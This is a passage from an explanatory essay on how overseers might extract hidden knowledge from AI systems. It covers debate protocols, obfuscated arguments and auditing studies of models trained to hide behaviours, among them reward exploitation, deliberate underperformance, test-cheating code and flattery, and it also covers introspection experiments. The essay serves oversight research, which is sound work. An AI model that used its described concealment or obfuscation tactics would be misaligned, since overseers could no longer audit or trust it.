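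Nearly five years later, ARC is still looking for a solution. One direction in the 2021 report was to distinguish the reasons the two reporters give consistent answers. The optional "right reasons" tool on ARC's current list of ingredients has a similar aim. ARC's 2026 estimates for networks with random weights don't yet address this problem.

### Copies as assistants and opponents

Iterated amplification lets the overseer question many copies at once. An overseer who can't tell whether a story is original might ask one copy to summarise the plot, another to list books with similar plots, and others to compare them. This may well turn up the book the story was copied from. If it doesn't, the overseer will conclude that the story is original. In the distillation step, developers then train the next model to give that answer, even if the model has an internal value indicating that the story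 was copied. The result is a human simulator that imitates a person assisted by many copies.

Debate is meant to give the copies a reason to expose what they find. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then judges which gave the most true and useful information. In one of the practical schemes in *Towards formalizing universality*, the debaters also share weights and internal activity with the overseen network throughout its training.

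Sharing weights gives both debaters access to the same internal states. If the network computes a "memorised" value, a debater with the same weights and input can compute it too, and can perhaps learn to use it in an argument. But training rewards the debater for persuading the judge. A debater that can name the book and the page will win, so it has a good reason to look for them. If the network has stored only the fact that the story is memorised, without the title, one debater will say "stolen" and the other "original". The judge can't tell which is right, so training gives neither debater much reason to report the value.

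Debate can also use a copy to check what a debater meant. In *Debate update*, a 2020 account of debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. For AI debaters, they suggested saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can later question this copy without telling it which part of the argument is now in dispute. The copy is no more honest than the debater, but it doesn't know which lie would be useful, so the debater must either settle the details in advance or risk having its copy contradict it.

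### When neither debater can find the flaw

Cross-examining a copy can only reveal what the copy knows. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, the number from Christiano's example of a policy that testing can't expose. A quick mathematical test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which.

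A debater can use logic to hide a false claim among as many true ones as it likes. Suppose it wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and logicians count the second as true because its condition isn't met. The debater can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

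Barnes and Christiano could build less formal versions of this argument for all the physics problems they were using. Distrusting long arguments in which everything depends on every step would mean distrusting some honest ones too. Two of their honest arguments had about 30 claims each, even with less than half of the steps filled in. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single claim to favour the honest side.

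Suppose one of the story's ten parts is stolen, and a person can check one part in a week at a good library. The first debater argues that the story is original because each part is. The second debater, which has the same weights, finds a "memorised" value for the story as a whole. This value shows that the argument is wrong, but not which part the judge should check. If the second debater picks a part at random, the judge will usually find that it is original, and the first debater will win.

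Amplification has a similar weakness. In a comment under *Debate update*, one of its authors explained that a person may break a question down into sub-questions that the assistants don't know how to answer. Nobody can always tell such a breakdown from a good one without working through the whole tree of sub-questions.

Debaters can avoid the problem by writing out the entire argument for the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) takes this approach, and its protocols let an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation that is short in the AI's own terms may be too long to write out in terms a person can judge.

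### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* answers the question and breaks its answer down into subclaims. An *estimator* assigns probabilities to the subclaims, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right. In the next round, the prover breaks that subclaim down further, and it earns points if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with the old one in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

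For the story with one stolen part, the estimator can assign each part a 90 per cent chance of being original while also concluding that exactly one is stolen. It can therefore reject the whole story without identifying the stolen part. Suppose the prover picks a part, claims that 90 per cent is too low, and has a person check it. The prover gains 0.1 if the part is original, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is stolen. On average, it gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the obfuscated argument no longer gives it an advantage.

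Now suppose that all ten parts are original, and a dishonest estimator gives the same figures. An honest prover can pick any part and correctly say that its figure is too low. But it gains only 0.1, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the story as a whole.

The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. The argument that the story is original has a ρ of 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. If the claim is just that most studies support the drug, ρ is 4. To deny this claim outright, the estimator must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some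 study, and the prover can exploit such a large error.

Stability also affects how strong a training signal each debate gives. If the argument is broken down to a depth of three, the protocol guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ⁴, which is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the story. The estimator can keep a lying prover's average payoff close to zero, so training has to detect differences of roughly these sizes. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. This is a safe way to fail, but it makes the protocol poorly suited to judging originality, since one stolen part is enough to make a story unoriginal.

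The protocol also assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its honest argument. The argument must end in claims that people can judge, so the protocol is of little use for a "memorised" value that the network can't connect to evidence a person could check.

The estimator also has to keep up with the prover. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, Irving said that a prover shouldn't be able to hide things from an estimator that is a similar model and can see its thoughts or its context. He didn't expect this to hold if the prover was much stronger. Sharing weights helps because it makes the two debaters similar. The theorem guarantees that a good enough estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing than the prover, but the extra computing includes a factor that grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the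 number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so nobody could run that method in practice. Developers would have to hope that training finds an estimator just as good.

An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error caused by its definition of stability, and three of the current authors found and fixed it. Barnes, who had described the original problem, admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. She had always been concerned about honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones too, and the new protocol rejects many of those. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that every debate protocol it lists, including this one, is insufficient in some way.

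In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator to play this game. Both started as copies of a language model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they debated answers to questions about long passages of text. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The prover and estimator settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the model's small size isn't the only reason, because training may not find the honest strategies that the theory favours. An experiment with such a small model can't show whether they're right. It also departed from the protocol by training the estimator directly on correct labels, which larger AI models supplied. An overseer that needs to ask its copy about undetectable tampering wouldn't have those labels.

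## What do experiments on trained models show?

To measure how much of a model's knowledge an overseer can extract, researchers must establish independently what the model knows. They usually do this by training the model to use a certain fact while denying that it knows it, and checking that its behaviour depends on the fact. An auditor, either a person or another AI system, then runs the model and looks for the hidden fact. The auditor is in much the same position as an overseer with a copy of a system, except that the researchers can tell the auditor afterwards whether it was right.

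### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models to keep a secret. The word model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The instruction model receives an ordinary request and a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. It follows the second instruction, such as to reply in Polish, but never reveals it. The gender model gives answers that suit a woman (or, in another version, a man) but says it has no information about the user's gender. Its training data never states the gender, so the model had to infer it from the sample answers.

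The researchers tested whether the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks they could do well only by using the secret. For example, the gender model answered questions with two options, where the right answer depended on the user's gender. The models trained to keep secrets scored about as well as ordinary models that had the secret written in their prompts, while ordinary models without it scored at or near chance. This test is close to Christiano's counterfactual procedure for assigning beliefs, since the male and female versions of the model answer the same questions differently.

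The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The researchers tested it on 1,000 replies each from the word and gender models and 1,600 from the instruction model.

The best methods used only text and did not look inside the models. In one of them, called prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model finishes it. In another, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor found the gender and the instruction more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the models were refusing to reveal them. Guessing the gender at random would work half the time. The methods worked much less well on the word model, because training had strongly suppressed that English word.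 The auditor succeeded more often when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

An overseer could try prefilling on the stolen story by starting the copy's reply with "I took this story from a book called". A copy that had made the story up might also finish the sentence with an invented title, but the overseer could at least look the title up. Cywiński's auditor had an easier job because every secret-keeper had a secret and the auditor knew roughly what it was.

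Reading the models' internal values also helped, but less. One method, the logit lens, takes a middle layer's values and works out which words the model would predict if that layer were the last. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from models without the secret. Those readings mostly didn't help the auditor, so the useful signal must have come from the secret.

Cywiński and colleagues think the readings did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case the secret has little or no effect on what the model computes. Even a full trace records only what the copy computed in that run. If the copy declines to discuss its sources, the trace of that conversation may contain nothing about the book. The overseer would do better to examine the run in which the copy wrote the story.

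Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers trained the word and gender models only on examples that involved the secret. This left such strong traces that reading the word model's internal values was far too effective. The advantage of this method shrank when they mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations. A secret learned during ordinary training might leave even weaker traces.

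### An audit of 56 models

Guessing one of two genders is much easier than finding out whether anything is wrong with a model. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four human teams investigated a model without knowing that it had a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. Three teams found the aim. In another 2025 audit, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

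People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator on a much larger collection of models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally.

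The researchers instilled each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess to the behaviour. The milder version of this training only gave the models evasive replies to imitate, while the stronger version also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set. Some of the overall success rates were:

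| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus internal changes meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

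The helper is another model that writes many varied prompts and runs them all. Without it, the same querying techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation. The investigator could have written varied prompts itself but usually didn't, so unlimited runs of a model don't help much unless you know which prompts to use.

Five tools that read or changed a model's internal values helped with only some of the models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. With them, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2 per cent.

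The internal values could still have contained the answer. On one of the easier models, which was sceptical of AI regulation, conversation alone succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal values into features that people can label, raised this to 8 by revealing features related to AI policy and criticism of governments. Prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model. For the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that worked on internal values helped, but having the model write the user's messages exposed the flattery in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how it treated different companies.

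Even these success rates somewhat overstate how well an investigator would do in practice. The researchers knew which of the ten guesses was right, but a real overseer with ten suspicions would still need to find out which, if any, was true. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that they trained in each behaviour separately and on purpose, which may make it easier to find than one that develops gradually. All their main results come from a single base model, which is considerably weaker than today's best.

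### Evidence that the investigator had and didn't use

The investigator failed several times after a tool had already shown it the relevant evidence. One of the 56 models cheats at impossible programming problems by writing code that produces the expected answers only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on. The investigator read summaries that plainly described the rising enthusiasm but mistook it for flattery.

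A clue like this is easy to check once someone has suggested the right explanation, but the investigator had to come up with that explanation. An overseer trying to translate its copy's internal values has the same problem, because the trace doesn't show which translation to test.

Extra evidence also sometimes made the investigator worse. When the researchers altered the models' internal numerical values to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. Summaries of earlier tests helped it find models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them). But the summaries distracted it from a concern for animal welfare that it normally found easily, reducing its successes from 60 of 64 to 37.

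In the theory of usable information, extra input never hurts on average, because the best reader ignores whatever doesn't help. The investigator could also have ignored the summaries, but it didn't identify them as unhelpful.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

If a copy's answers about itself depend on its internal state, an overseer can question the copy to learn things that its other outputs don't reveal. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this "privileged access" to hunger, which you can feel without watching yourself eat but other people have to infer from your behaviour. If a different model can read the same text and answer just as well, the copy's answer adds nothing.

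In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained a model on 30,000 examples to predict features of its own replies, such as their second character or whether they would be odd or even numbers. They then trained another model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of questions, models predicted themselves better. Llama 70B's predictions about itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than those of GPT-4o, a generally stronger model. When the researchers trained a model to behave differently, its predictions about itself changed too, although they hadn't told it about the change.

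This is some evidence that a model can draw on more than its training data when it describes itself. It is less useful to an overseer with a copy, who can run the copy to see how it would respond, as the researchers did to check the predictions. Before this training, the models' predictions were no better than always giving the most common answer, and even trained models had trouble predicting long outputs such as stories.

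Binder's result may also have a simpler explanation than introspection. Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does because GPT-4o is less like Llama. Similarly, you might guess your twin's taste in films better than a stranger could, without being able to read your twin's mind.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared each model with others that were very like it. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and didn't train any of them to describe themselves. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave them:

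ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

If a model assigns S₁ a thousand times the probability of S₂, for example, ΔDirect is about 6.9. They also asked the models which sentence was better English and calculated a similar score, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of the two possible answers. If a model can introspect, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than the ΔDirect of the same model trained again from different random starting numbers.

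On the 294 sentence pairs that caused enough disagreement to be informative, a model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched a nearly identical model's. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result on four sets of 1,000 items each.

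The models usually answered questions about grammar correctly, so they had understood what was being asked. They seem to answer from general knowledge of English, as a linguist might, but to rely on something else when they write. Only one family of models in the study included nearly identical models, and the researchers acknowledge that larger, commercial models might do better.

A follow-up paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), proposes a stricter definition. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without this comparison, someone could count as introspecting when they read a thermometer that a doctor had used on them while they slept. They would correctly report a fever, but so would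 anyone else who read the thermometer.

The follow-up tested four commercial models on a setting called temperature, which controls how random their word choices are. The researchers asked each model for a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then asked whether its temperature was high or low. After crazy sentences the answer was nearly always "high", and after factual ones it was "low", whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

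Temperature is a rather hard test, though, because the program that picks the words applies it after the network has finished calculating. The network may therefore have had no internal state to report.

### Injected thoughts

A fairer test would ask a model about something that is definitely inside its network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by inserting the pattern for a concept, such as "dust", himself. To find the pattern, he recorded the model's internal values after a request to talk about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's internal values during a different conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

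Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't be inferring the concept from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting concepts also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

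In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model said that it didn't detect any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The concept had clearly affected the model's choice of words, but the model's report about itself was wrong.

An overseer should therefore treat a yes as good evidence of an injection, but a no as only weak evidence against one. The rate of false alarms is probably below 3 per cent, by the 3/n rule for events that never appear in n trials. But if an injection is as likely as not, and the model reports 20 per cent of injections and never raises a false alarm, a no lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to about 44 per cent. The model also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

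In another experiment, Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with an irrelevant word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But when he injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, it answered that the word was intentional. The model apparently based its answer on its earlier internal state, so altering that state led it to answer falsely. The same ability could make prefilling a confession less effective on more capable models, since a model that can tell that someone else began its confession may not finish it truthfully.

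Macar, Yang and colleagues later repeated the injection experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. They concluded that the ability comes largely from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey had found that models without this stage raised false alarms fairly often and did no better overall than guessing. The reliability of a copy's reports may therefore depend on its post-training, during which developers might also accidentally reward it for reassuring them.

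Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found that noticing an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. The models could often tell that something was wrong but not what it was, and then guessed common, concrete words like "apple". If an overseer asked the copy about the stolen story, the copy might similarly say, truthfully, that something about the paragraph was odd, and then name the wrong book.

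### What a model can put into words

Lindsey's experiments show that a model can sometimes report what is inside it, but not which of its internal states it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for these states in several Claude models. They measured how a small change in the internal values at one layer would affect what the model might say, either immediately or later on:

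J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of internal values at layer ℓ when the model has read as far as word t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. The fraction is a table of how much each final value changes when each earlier value changes slightly. E is the average of this table over many positions in 1,000 texts. With this average, the researchers could score every word in the model's vocabulary and list the words that the internal state made the model most ready to say. They call this method the Jacobian lens.

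The averaging is meant to pick out patterns that the model could put into words in many different situations. A pattern that produces a word in only one text won't score highly.

The lens often shows steps in the model's reasoning that don't appear in its output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. The lens also showed signs of misbehavior in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. In one, which was inclined to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

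This is the closest thing so far to an account of what a copy's internal values mean, but it covers only a small part of them. The researchers split the full pattern for a concept into a part that the lens can read and a part that it can't. The readable part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, yet it had nearly all the effect on the model's reports of the concept. The researchers asked a model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped only the readable part for that of another sport. The new sport then rose into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped everything else instead.

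The model uses the unreadable part of its internal state for other things. When researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the readable "Spanish" in its internal state with "French", the model said that the passage was in French. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So a copy could sincerely give a wrong answer about a fact that was guiding its writing. Similarly, Anthropic reports that without the readable part, Claude could still talk normally and recall simple facts, but lost its more advanced abilities.

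Another experiment used passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage neatly, a model has to keep track of how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues gave it one of three tasks, and in each case tried replacing any readable number in the forties with one in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers visible through the lens | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | The lines break in the same place |
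| Say how long the lines are | Yes | The answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, in more places | The answer changes from F to S |

The results were similar across 11 passages. The model used the line length in all three tasks, but the number became readable only when the model had to report it or reason with it. Stich suggested something similar about the men who looked at Hess's retouched photographs.

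An overseer that watched through the lens while the model continued a passage would see no numbers, and might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't keeping count. With a copy, the overseer could go back, ask about the line length and see the number appear. The "memorised" value might likewise be hidden while the copy writes the story and become readable when the overseer asks about its source. Even then, the lens might not show the book's title, because its basic form can only show words that the model stores as a single unit, and most titles are longer than that.
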